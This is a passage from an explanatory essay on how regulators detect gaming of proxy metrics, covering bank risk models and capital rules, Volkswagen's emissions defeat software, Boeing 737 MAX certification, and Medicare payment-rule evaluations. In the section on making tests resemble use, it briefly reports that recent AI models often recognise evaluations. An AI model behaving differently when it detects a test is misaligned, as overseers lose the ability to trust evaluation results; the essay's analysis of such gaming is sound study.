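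1. **Conceptual review.** Validators examine the theory, data and assumptions behind the model, and change its inputs to see whether the output behaves sensibly. For example, they might object that a model of loan defaults relies entirely on data from years of economic growth.
2. **Ongoing monitoring.** They check that the code and data still work as intended, compare the model with alternatives, and ask whether customers or markets have changed. They also study overrides, the cases where staff rejected the model's output.
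3. **Comparison with outcomes.** They compare predictions with what happened, using a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Bankers call this back-testing.

Frequent overrides often mean that a model needs revision. But a log of overrides would not have revealed the problem in Ontario's welfare offices, because caseworkers who entered false data got the decision they wanted without overriding the software.

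The guidance's main principle is *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people who can identify a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a quick launch has little incentive to object. OpenAI's testers were competent enough to sense that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but their unease was not a formal reason to block it. Facebook's integrity team had evidence but too little influence to get problems fixed.

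The OCC suggested judging validators' influence by whether banks had changed their models, or how they used them, after validators objected. This test is useful for any internal review team, because a team that has never stopped or changed anything is unlikely to have seen only good models.

Validators could follow all this guidance and still miss an incentive effect. The guidance defined model risk as harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs, and its examples, such as financial loss and a damaged reputation, were harms to the bank. If a bank's high interest rates caused the defaults it predicted, comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal this. A validator might notice that applicants had learned to game a credit score, but would probably treat this as a threat to the accuracy of the bank's predictions rather than as a harm to the applicants.

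### What replaced it in 2026

In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is less specific about how banks should carry them out.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
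|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally, people who did not develop the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are lacking, with other controls in place | Also possible for an urgent business need, with controls |
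| AI | No separate rules | Covers AI in general, but not generative or agentic AI |

The new text rightly adds that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how a bank organises its risk department, though an examiner can check an organisation chart much more easily than rigour. The guidance also states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

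Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A call centre's bonus formula that divides total call time by the number of calls would therefore not count as a model. This exclusion makes sense if the main danger is a wrong calculation, but much less sense for incentive effects, because a simple, correct formula can change behaviour a great deal.

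In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a presidential executive order. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure instead of their sophistication, so a simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the independence of validation and testing to the use, and the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

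### Why a bank gains from a low estimate

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, the money that its owners stand to lose before depositors and other lenders do. International rules from the Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors, require more capital for riskier loans. A bank multiplies the amount of each loan by a risk weight, and its capital must be at least a set percentage of the total, called risk-weighted assets.

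Under the original rules, every ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%. The 2004 revision, Basel II, let banks calculate the weights from their own estimates, including the borrower's probability of default and the share of the loan the bank would lose after a default. Supervisors had to approve a bank's models first, but the bank then supplied the estimates, and lower estimates saved it money.

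Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to companies and expects 1.5% of them to default within a year, but reports 0.8%. The loans and default rates are invented, but the risk weights are those that *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives for a typical corporate loan.

| | Honest estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.5% | 0.8% |
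| Risk weight | 90% | 75% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €900 million | €750 million |
| Capital required, at 8% | €72 million | €60 million |

The low estimate frees €12 million of capital, enough for another €200 million of similar loans, though the borrowers are as risky as before. The bank has gamed reported risk, which is a proxy metric for real risk.

Back-testing would expose this quickly only at a large bank. If the €1 billion consists of 1,000 loans, the bank has predicted eight defaults and should expect 15. If its low estimate were right and defaults were independent, the chance of 15 or more defaults would be below 2%. A bank with 100 loans and a true default rate of 1.5% would have no defaults in about 22% of years. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so several years with few defaults are weak evidence that the bank's estimate is right.

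A validator at one bank has data only on that bank's loans. Researchers with data from many banks can pool the loans and check whether the banks with the most to gain from low risk estimates report the lowest risks.

### What banks reported

German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so at any one time some loans had capital requirements that depended on the bank's own model, while others were still under the standard rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) used this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* to compare loans to the same firm in the same year.

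The banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so a bank that predicted 15 defaults among 1,000 loans would have had 20 to 25. Loans made under the model-based system had lower risk weights than loans under the standard rules, but they defaulted more often and lost more money.

The model-based loans had lower estimated risk than the others but more defaults. An unexpected recession could make honest estimates look too low, and Germany went through the financial crisis soon after the change, but a recession does not explain this difference between the loans. Banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. In the published version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) report that banks with more to gain underreported risk more.

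Plosser and Santos compared what different banks reported about the same borrower. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and from 2009 supervisors collected risk estimates every quarter from the largest participating banks. The study covers 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, it measures how far a bank's estimated probability of default was from the reporting banks' median.

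On average, the most optimistic bank's estimates were 25% below the median, and the most pessimistic bank's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower risks, with estimates about 0.07 points lower for each percentage point less in their main capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point.

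This design does not show whose estimates were right, and it covers only 15 banks. Some of them were still on a trial run, so their estimates did not yet determine their capital. But the banks with lower estimates had lower capital ratios. Low estimates raise a bank's ratio, so they do not explain this pattern, and incompetence would produce errors in both directions. The pattern was also stronger for large, risky loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for companies not listed on a stock exchange, where outsiders have less information to check the estimates against.

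SR 11-7 was in force for ten of the 14 quarters in this study. The relationship appeared among both American and foreign banks, though for the American banks it was not statistically significant on one of the two measures of capital. The study did not examine the banks' validation teams, so it can't show that they failed. But separating validators from developers does not remove an incentive that the whole bank shares, since a validator with no personal stake in a model may still work for a bank that would like a lower estimate. Many modelling choices are also defensible on their own, so a bank could reach a low estimate without making any choice that a validator would reject.

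Banks' models of trading losses can be tested much faster. A bank reports the daily loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three days a year, and its actual profit or loss is known the next day. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported level more often in the following quarter.

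This happened even though the Basel rules increase a bank's capital requirement for trading if its losses too often exceed the level it reported. A bank short of capital may risk a penalty next year to get a lower requirement now. Frequent checks therefore help detect gaming but do not necessarily deter it.

### Could the banks simply know more?

Banks can disagree about a loan for good reasons. Some are better at recovering money after a default, so they would lose less on the same loan. A bank that has worked with a company for 20 years may know that the company is safer than it looks from its accounts. Forcing every bank to report the same number would discard this knowledge, which Basel II was designed to use.

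In *How may risk weights differ across banks*, Dietsch, Fraisse and Frappa (2015) suggest adapting the internal-model approach for loans to large companies rather than replacing it. If differences in banks' estimates of losses after default turn out to be unjustified, supervisors could examine those estimates more closely and write more rules for calculating them.

Plosser and Santos found a link between banks' capital and their estimates of the probability of default, which should depend only on the borrower. They found no link between capital and estimates of losses after default, where banks' abilities differ most. They also checked whether the first link arose because low-capital banks joined loans they thought were safe. Banks that arranged loans had other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower, yet for new loans the link was, if anything, stronger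 among these banks.

Interest rates also provide evidence against the argument that low-capital banks were more optimistic because they had better information. Their estimates explained the rates on the loans they arranged less well than other banks' estimates did. If they had better information, their estimates should have done at least as well. These banks seem to have set prices using information that they left out of their reports to supervisors. Better information probably accounts for some of the disagreement between banks, but it does not explain why the banks short of capital were the optimistic ones.

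### What supervisors can detect and limit

Supervisors can ask several banks to estimate the risk of the same loans, either real ones, as in the American data, or a hypothetical portfolio. This *benchmarking* takes little effort and lets them identify banks with unusually low estimates without waiting for defaults. It can't detect a bias that all the banks share. Once banks know that supervisors compare their estimates, they may also start to report what they expect other banks to report. Plosser and Santos liken this to a contest in which people guess the average opinion instead of giving their own. The estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate. SR 11-7 warned that agreement with a benchmark can give false comfort.

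On-site reviews go deeper because inspectors can read the code and test the data. From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks in its targeted review of internal models, which meant inspectors could also find mistakes common to many banks. The review increased the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. This suggests that the faults tended to understate risk, since corrections to random faults should have roughly cancelled out. But some of the increase was deliberate caution where data were poor, so the total does not measure how much banks gamed their models.

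Supervisors' incentives matter too. In a review of this research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) find that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant. National regulators also have to balance financial stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. Both points support supervision by a body such as the European Central Bank, although distant supervisors may know less about local borrowers.

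Detection deters banks only if it has consequences. Plosser and Santos note that the credit-risk rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. If holding the extra €12 million of capital cost the bank €1 million a year, and the chance of getting caught were one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed €10 million to make honest reporting cheaper.

The Basel Committee has also reduced what banks gain from a low estimate. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes a 2016 proposal to overhaul the credit-risk rules covering around 70% of assets at large, sophisticated banks. The final 2017 agreement went less far. For loans to large companies, banks may no longer use their own estimates of losses after default, but they may still estimate the probability of default, the estimate in which Plosser and Santos found the bias.

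The same agreement introduced an *output floor*, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. In the example, if the standard weight is 100%, the floor is €725 million. The bank's low estimate gives €750 million, so it would still save the full €12 million. The floor would stop a more extreme reduction, whether the bank had gamed its model or its borrowers really were very safe.

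Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules, and the OCC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a proposal by US regulators, would substantially simplify the risk-based requirements for the largest banks. A simple rule is harder to game through modelling, but if every company loan needs the same capital, a bank can earn more from that capital by choosing riskier borrowers who pay higher interest. Supervisors have to decide whether they would rather deal with banks gaming their models or banks making riskier loans.

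### Why defaults can be checked

The evidence against banks' models is strong largely because a bank has to write down a prediction and someone later records whether the borrower defaulted. Banks can delay recognising a bad loan, but rarely indefinitely. Incentive effects are seldom recorded so clearly. Before its 2018 ranking change, Facebook predicted how many more posts people would write, but not how hostile those posts would be. Uber drivers' trip records omit the offers they refused.

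An organisation can create a better record by forecasting, before launch, an outcome it does not control. The call centre could predict that a bonus for short calls will not change the share of callers who ring back, and have the telephone company count repeat calls. If the share rises from 10% to 20%, the manager can't easily deny that the call centre expected no change.

Even a complete record of outcomes does not show what would have happened under different rules. Behn and colleagues could study how banks responded to the capital rules because some loans moved to the new system before others, so the two groups could be compared. A regulator that wants to know how people respond to a new scoring system could phase it in, preferably in random order, to allow a similar comparison.

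## Vehicle emissions tests and aircraft certification

Defaults eventually expose a bank that underestimates its risks. Carmakers long faced no comparable check, because regulators rarely measured emissions from cars already sold. Aircraft makers do face such a check, but it can be a crash. In both industries, the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence for approval. Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during the official test. Boeing made assumptions about how pilots would respond to a fault and tested those assumptions without most of the alarms that real pilots would face.

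### How a car recognised its test

In the United States, a carmaker runs most of the emissions tests on a new model itself and sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of them. In a laboratory, a driver runs the car on rollers, following a set schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The rules fix the speeds, temperature and duration so that two laboratories will get nearly the same result for the same car and no manufacturer can gain from an easy route or a mild day.

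But a test this predictable is easy to recognise. A car on rollers speeds up and slows down for half an hour without anyone turning the steering wheel. According to the EPA's September 2015 violation notice to Volkswagen, the company's software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

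Volkswagen had a reason to do this, because full emission control burns extra fuel or uses up a urea solution that someone has to refill, depending on the system. The laboratory result was a proxy metric for pollution on the road, and the software improved the result without reducing that pollution.

### A road test for $69,000

The people who exposed this had hoped to show that diesel cars could be clean. Road tests in Europe had found high emissions. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, decided to test diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the cost of the tests at about $69,000, a little over a third of what their team at West Virginia University had proposed.

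*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars in spring 2013, using portable equipment that measures the exhaust as the car moves. The researchers drove the cars on set routes in California and drove one of them nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, as ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) also gives the figures for the two Volkswagens among the three cars.

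| Car | Emission control | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores the gases | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea system | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea system | Generally at or below the limit |

Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory. A broken part would probably have raised emissions there too, so the laboratory results suggested that the cause was something about how the cars ran on the road. The BMW's results showed that driving a diesel on the road did not by itself cause high emissions.

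The university succeeded because it tested the cars under different conditions. Independence alone does not explain the result, since California's laboratory was also independent of Volkswagen. The laboratory's rollers produced the signals that the software used to recognize a test, so the cars would have kept passing however many times the official test was repeated.

Tests of three cars could not prove that anyone had cheated, and the university had no power to demand an explanation. It delivered its final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted using the software only after regulators demanded an explanation, and disclosed that its cars, including the newest, had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The admission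 came in September 2015, almost 16 months after the report. By then, cars with the software had passed official testing for seven model years, from 2009 to 2015, the range given in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

### Europe's on-road tests

The EU was already preparing an on-road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and almost all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to the European Commission's working group on the new test. The test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A car carries portable measuring equipment on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, divided roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving. Traffic, hills and weather vary, so software can't recognise the test by a fixed schedule of speeds.

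The results vary too, which makes a fair limit harder to set. The EU at first let diesels emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80, and later reduced this to about 1.5 times. Even the 168-milligram limit would have caught the Volkswagens. The Passat's best result was five times the American limit of about 43 milligrams per kilometre, or about 217 milligrams.

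Roadside measurements in European cities have since found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules than from earlier ones that had met the same laboratory limit. The improvement can't all be attributed to the road test, because a more demanding laboratory test was introduced in the same month. Manufacturers know which temperatures, altitudes and driving styles the road test allows, so they could still design a car that is clean only under those conditions. Regulators can discourage this by sometimes testing under other conditions.

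### Boeing's employees as the regulator's staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. The law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who check and approve their own company's designs on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office oversees these employees and keeps some decisions for itself.

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its staff in reviewing how it had approved the plane's flight controls. The resulting report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), reports that Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

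The FAA initially let Boeing's delegated staff accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the design met the rules, and it delegated more as the project went on. It first kept safety documents related to MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, but later delegated those too. The reviewers found that information about MCAS was so scattered across documents and groups that the FAA had trouble seeing what the software could do. They believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

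The review also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. Employees were supposed to try to resolve difficult issues inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly on some technical points, but then had to summarise the conversation for Boeing's delegated organisation. By the standard of the 2011 banking guidance, these employees may have had the competence to challenge a design, but their incentives and influence were weak.

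### Four seconds to respond

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the wings were already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS corrected this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, so a false reading could set it off when the angle was normal.

Boeing considered this possibility in its safety assessment. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once, and use a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed.

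The international reviewers traced how quickly pilots were expected to respond to guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

The reviewers found no studies to support these times. The three-second figure dated to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. But manufacturers had to justify their assumption only if they allowed less than one second for recognition, so they had little reason to measure how long pilots really took.

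Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the controls get heavier and notice the nose drop. However, Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor. In real flight, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore did not measure how pilots would respond when they also had to work out which of several warnings mattered most, as the crews did.

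The safety board describes three flights on which a sensor failed in this way:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Countered several nose-down movements, then cut off the electric trim; switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Used the trim switches against more than 20 movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | All 189 people died |
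| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Partly countered the first movement and apparently cut off the electric trim after the second, then apparently switched it back on shortly before impact | All 157 people died |

Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the Ethiopian flight, the first stabiliser movement lasted nine seconds and covered about 2.4 degrees. Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because pilots would rebalance the plane each time. The NTSB said when it published the report that it had not judged the pilots' actions and had left that to the accident investigations.

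Two other official checks were less demanding than real flight. In one test of how the plane handled out of balance, Boeing assumed the trim would move for three seconds at 0.2 degrees a second, a total of 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's speed, it would have moved 0.81 degrees. Boeing's engineering simulator also failed to reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which crews have to use once they cut off the electric trim. That force rises with speed and with how far out of balance the plane is.

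The FAA's first remedy also depended on pilots. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered an expanded written procedure for cutting off the electric trim and leaving it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently cut it off, but the plane was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level.

The assessment had not kept up with the design either. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. According to the safety board, pilots tried the change in a simulator and the hazard rating stayed the same. But the international reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the later versions of the software, including the one the FAA certified. The sensor was unchanged from the previous 737, so the rules for modified aircraft did not require Boeing to reassess it, even though a false reading could now cause MCAS to move the tail. The reviewers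 concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed those rules, but the rules did not adequately cover how a change interacts with the rest of the plane.

The safety board made seven recommendations. Among other things, it asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and to develop better methods of checking assumptions about pilots.

### The case for delegation

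The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. It would need to hire hundreds of specialists, many of whom already work for manufacturers and know the designs better than an outsider could. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that Congress has encouraged delegation, and the international reviewers describe it as common worldwide.

Aviation also became very safe under this system. At the time of the review, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and the United States had had one airline passenger death in more than ten years. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless, but it does not show that delegation made flying safe, because training, maintenance and accident investigation improved too. Most of the planes in this record also had simpler software than the newest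 designs.

Taking work back from manufacturers would not always help. The regulators' own laboratory tests failed to catch Volkswagen, and an FAA engineer who relied on the four-second guidance might have accepted the same hazard rating as Boeing. The reviewers seem right that the amount of delegation does not in itself make planes unsafe, provided the regulator understands what it is delegating, but the FAA lacked that understanding with MCAS.

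### What changed in the law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The resulting rule, as published on govinfo, still allows delegation but limits it. For a critical design feature, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings or the review of a safety assessment until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating review of the MCAS documents.

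The FAA has also tried to protect delegated employees. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a 2022 policy requires manufacturers to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, and lets these employees speak to FAA officials at any time. Congress later extended several parts of the Act and added yearly training for delegated employees, according to FAA testimony.

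The FAA approved the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. On 20 October it approved the largest, the MAX 10. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the Act's full requirements.

That approval triggered two deadlines, described in FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have an improved system for measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Existing planes must have both by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. These protections add to the changes Boeing made to MCAS before the fleet returned to service. It is too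 early to know whether the Act has made new designs safer, because Boeing does not expect to deliver the first MAX 10 until 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026).

### Making a test resemble use

An evaluator should expect a system, or the people who run it, to behave differently during a test. The people need no special software to do this if they are told about the test in advance. Recent AI models often recognise evaluations, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

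The FAA took the final safety check on each finished plane away from Boeing, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that their findings were similar and that the FAA returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. Alternating weeks is a sensible design, similar to the switchback tests that platforms use. But Boeing knew about the comparison and wanted the task back, so it had a reason to be especially careful. Unannounced checks over the next few years would show whether Boeing maintains its standards.

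A call centre can make the same mistakes when it tests a bonus for short calls. Suppose the manager hires test callers who all ring from the same number and ask the same hard question. Agents soon recognise them and end none of the test calls early, while the telephone company's records show that 10% of ordinary calls end within ten seconds. As with the Volkswagens, the difference between the two figures is more informative than the test result. Varying the callers would help, but the manager also needs to pay the bonus in full and run the trial at busy times, when agents have a queue of callers and several other tasks.

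## How health-care payment rules are evaluated for the behaviour they reward

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, often tests new payment rules by using them to pay hospitals and doctors for treating patients. Evaluators then find out what the hospitals and doctors did differently. They have much better data than anyone who studies a social platform from outside, because Medicare keeps claims records of the treatments it pays for, approved researchers can use those records, and each rule starts on a known date. The law also requires a published evaluation of many of these tests.

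### The duty to evaluate

In 2010, Congress created the Innovation Center within the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The center tests payment "models", which here means sets of payment rules, not software. The law requires the government to evaluate how each model affects spending and the quality of care, including patient outcomes, and to publish the results "in a timely fashion" (Social Security Administration, *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*).

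CMS normally hires research firms to evaluate its payment models. The firms compare patients in a model with similar patients outside it, before and after the model starts. If spending falls by 10% in the model and by 4% outside it, they attribute the difference of six percentage points to the model. This is reasonable only if spending would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the model.

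When hospitals choose whether to take part in a payment model, it is doubtful that comparing them with other hospitals shows the model's effect. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that wants to reform the Innovation Center, notes that participants picked the models most likely to be profitable for them. In 2016 the center avoided this problem by choosing metropolitan areas at random and requiring hospitals there to follow a new payment rule for hip and knee replacements. Hospitals gained or lost money depending on the total cost of the operation and the next 90 days of care.

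*Two-Year Evaluation of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* (Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues, 2019) found that spending per operation fell by $812, or 3.1%, relative to other areas, mainly because hospitals sent fewer patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities. Complications did not rise significantly. The researchers also found no sign that hospitals had started to avoid high-risk patients, an obvious way to save money under this rule.

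The government must change or end a payment model unless it expects the model to save money without harming care, or to improve care without costing more. Medicare's chief actuary has to certify the spending forecast. To expand a model nationwide, the government needs another certification from the actuary and must find that patients will not lose benefits. Paragon counts only four models out of 90 that have got that far.

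One of the four required *prior authorization*, meaning approval before treatment, for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides. Its evaluators found no resulting rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025).

The low number of expansions suggests that evaluation keeps weak models from spreading. But testing models also costs money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that the Innovation Center raised federal spending by $5.4 billion over its first decade. Outsiders also cannot enforce the rule about bad results, because the law bars courts from reviewing decisions to change, end or expand a model.

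### The readmissions penalty

Some of Medicare's largest incentives never went through the Innovation Center. In 2010 Congress also created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which penalises hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of discharge. Payment cuts began in October 2012, initially for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Because the program applied to most American hospitals at once, evaluators had no similar group of hospitals under the old rules for comparison.

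For each condition, Medicare calculates

excess ratio = predicted readmissions ÷ expected readmissions

The ratio's numerator is based largely on the hospital's own record, and its denominator is the number of readmissions an average hospital would have with the same patients. If the ratio is above 1, Medicare multiplies the hospital's payments for that condition by the excess. It adds up the results across conditions and reduces the hospital's total payments accordingly, by up to 3%. Medicare has since changed the comparison to account for how many poor patients a hospital treats.

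Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 heart-failure patients at $10,000 each, and 220 are readmitted when Medicare expected 200. The ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1.1, so the penalty is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each of the 20 extra readmissions costs the hospital $50,000, five times what Medicare pays for a readmission.

The hospital could avoid the penalty by phoning patients after discharge and checking their medicines. It could also record more of each patient's illnesses, so that Medicare expects 220 readmissions instead of 200. Or it could place returning patients "under observation", which Medicare counts as outpatient care even if they spend the night in a hospital bed. The last two would be gaming if care did not improve. Worse, a hospital might turn away someone who needed to be readmitted.

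Early results suggested that the penalty worked. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) found that readmission rates for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while rates for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. Observation stays for the targeted conditions rose from 2.6% to 4.7%, but hospitals with larger increases in these stays did not have larger falls in readmissions. The researchers concluded that hospitals were not simply relabelling readmissions as observation stays.

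*Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019) was less favourable. It counted every return to hospital between 2012 and 2015, including emergency visits and observation stays. Total returns rose because those two categories grew by more than readmissions fell. This is compatible with the earlier study, because observation stays were also growing for other reasons, such as Medicare's auditors challenging short admissions, and could rise everywhere without anyone trying to avoid the penalty. But patients who return to hospital for a night may not care whether the stay is classed as an observation or a readmission.

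### How a longer form looked like better care

Changes in diagnosis coding cast more serious doubt on the first results. In *Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction*, Ibrahim, Dimick and colleagues (2018) estimated that 63% of the apparent improvement came from hospitals recording their patients as sicker, which looks like gaming on a large scale.

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) offered a more innocent explanation in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*. At about the time Congress announced the penalty, the electronic claim form was expanded to hold many more diagnoses. Hospitals filled the extra spaces, so patients looked sicker on paper and expected readmissions rose. Correcting for this reduced the estimated fall in readmissions for targeted conditions by 48%. After the researchers also adjusted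 for differences in starting rates, the remaining fall was no larger than in comparison groups the penalty did not cover.

However, coding cannot explain a fall in raw readmission rates. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reported in 2018 that raw rates had also fallen faster for the targeted conditions. Some of this faster fall may have occurred because hospitals with high rates had more room to improve. The penalty probably prevented some readmissions, but considerably fewer than the first figures suggested.

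### Did the penalty cost lives?

Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) studied 115,245 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality Outcomes in Heart Failure*. After the penalties began, readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. If the penalties caused the rise in deaths, that harm far outweighed the benefit of fewer readmissions.

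Two larger studies disagreed about whether it did. In a 2018 paper in *JAMA*, Wadhera and colleagues analysed about 8 million hospital stays, divided into four periods of two and a half years. The share of heart-failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge was already rising before the law, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods. It then rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and another 0.52 after the penalties began. The acceleration amounts to about 25 extra deaths per 10,000 patients in each of the last two periods. Deaths after pneumonia also accelerated, but deaths after heart attacks did not.

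In *JAMA Network Open* the same year, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues examined Medicare records month by month. The death rate after discharge for heart failure rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, but the researchers found no change in the trend when Congress announced the penalty or when it took effect. Over the same years, the death rate in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%.

These competent researchers used much the same records but disagreed, mainly about what would have happened without the penalty. They could not settle this from the data because almost every hospital came under the rule at once. Comparing long periods may show an acceleration where fitting a monthly trend shows a steady rise.

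The result also depends on when the count starts. If hospitals discharge dying patients sooner, perhaps to a hospice, more deaths happen after discharge and fewer before it, even though no one dies earlier. When Wadhera and colleagues instead counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant link with the start of the penalties. That makes a large effect on deaths unlikely, but a small one would still matter in a programme that covers millions of patients. Introducing the penalties in randomly chosen areas first, as with joint replacements, would have given a much clearer answer.

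### Separating coding from illness

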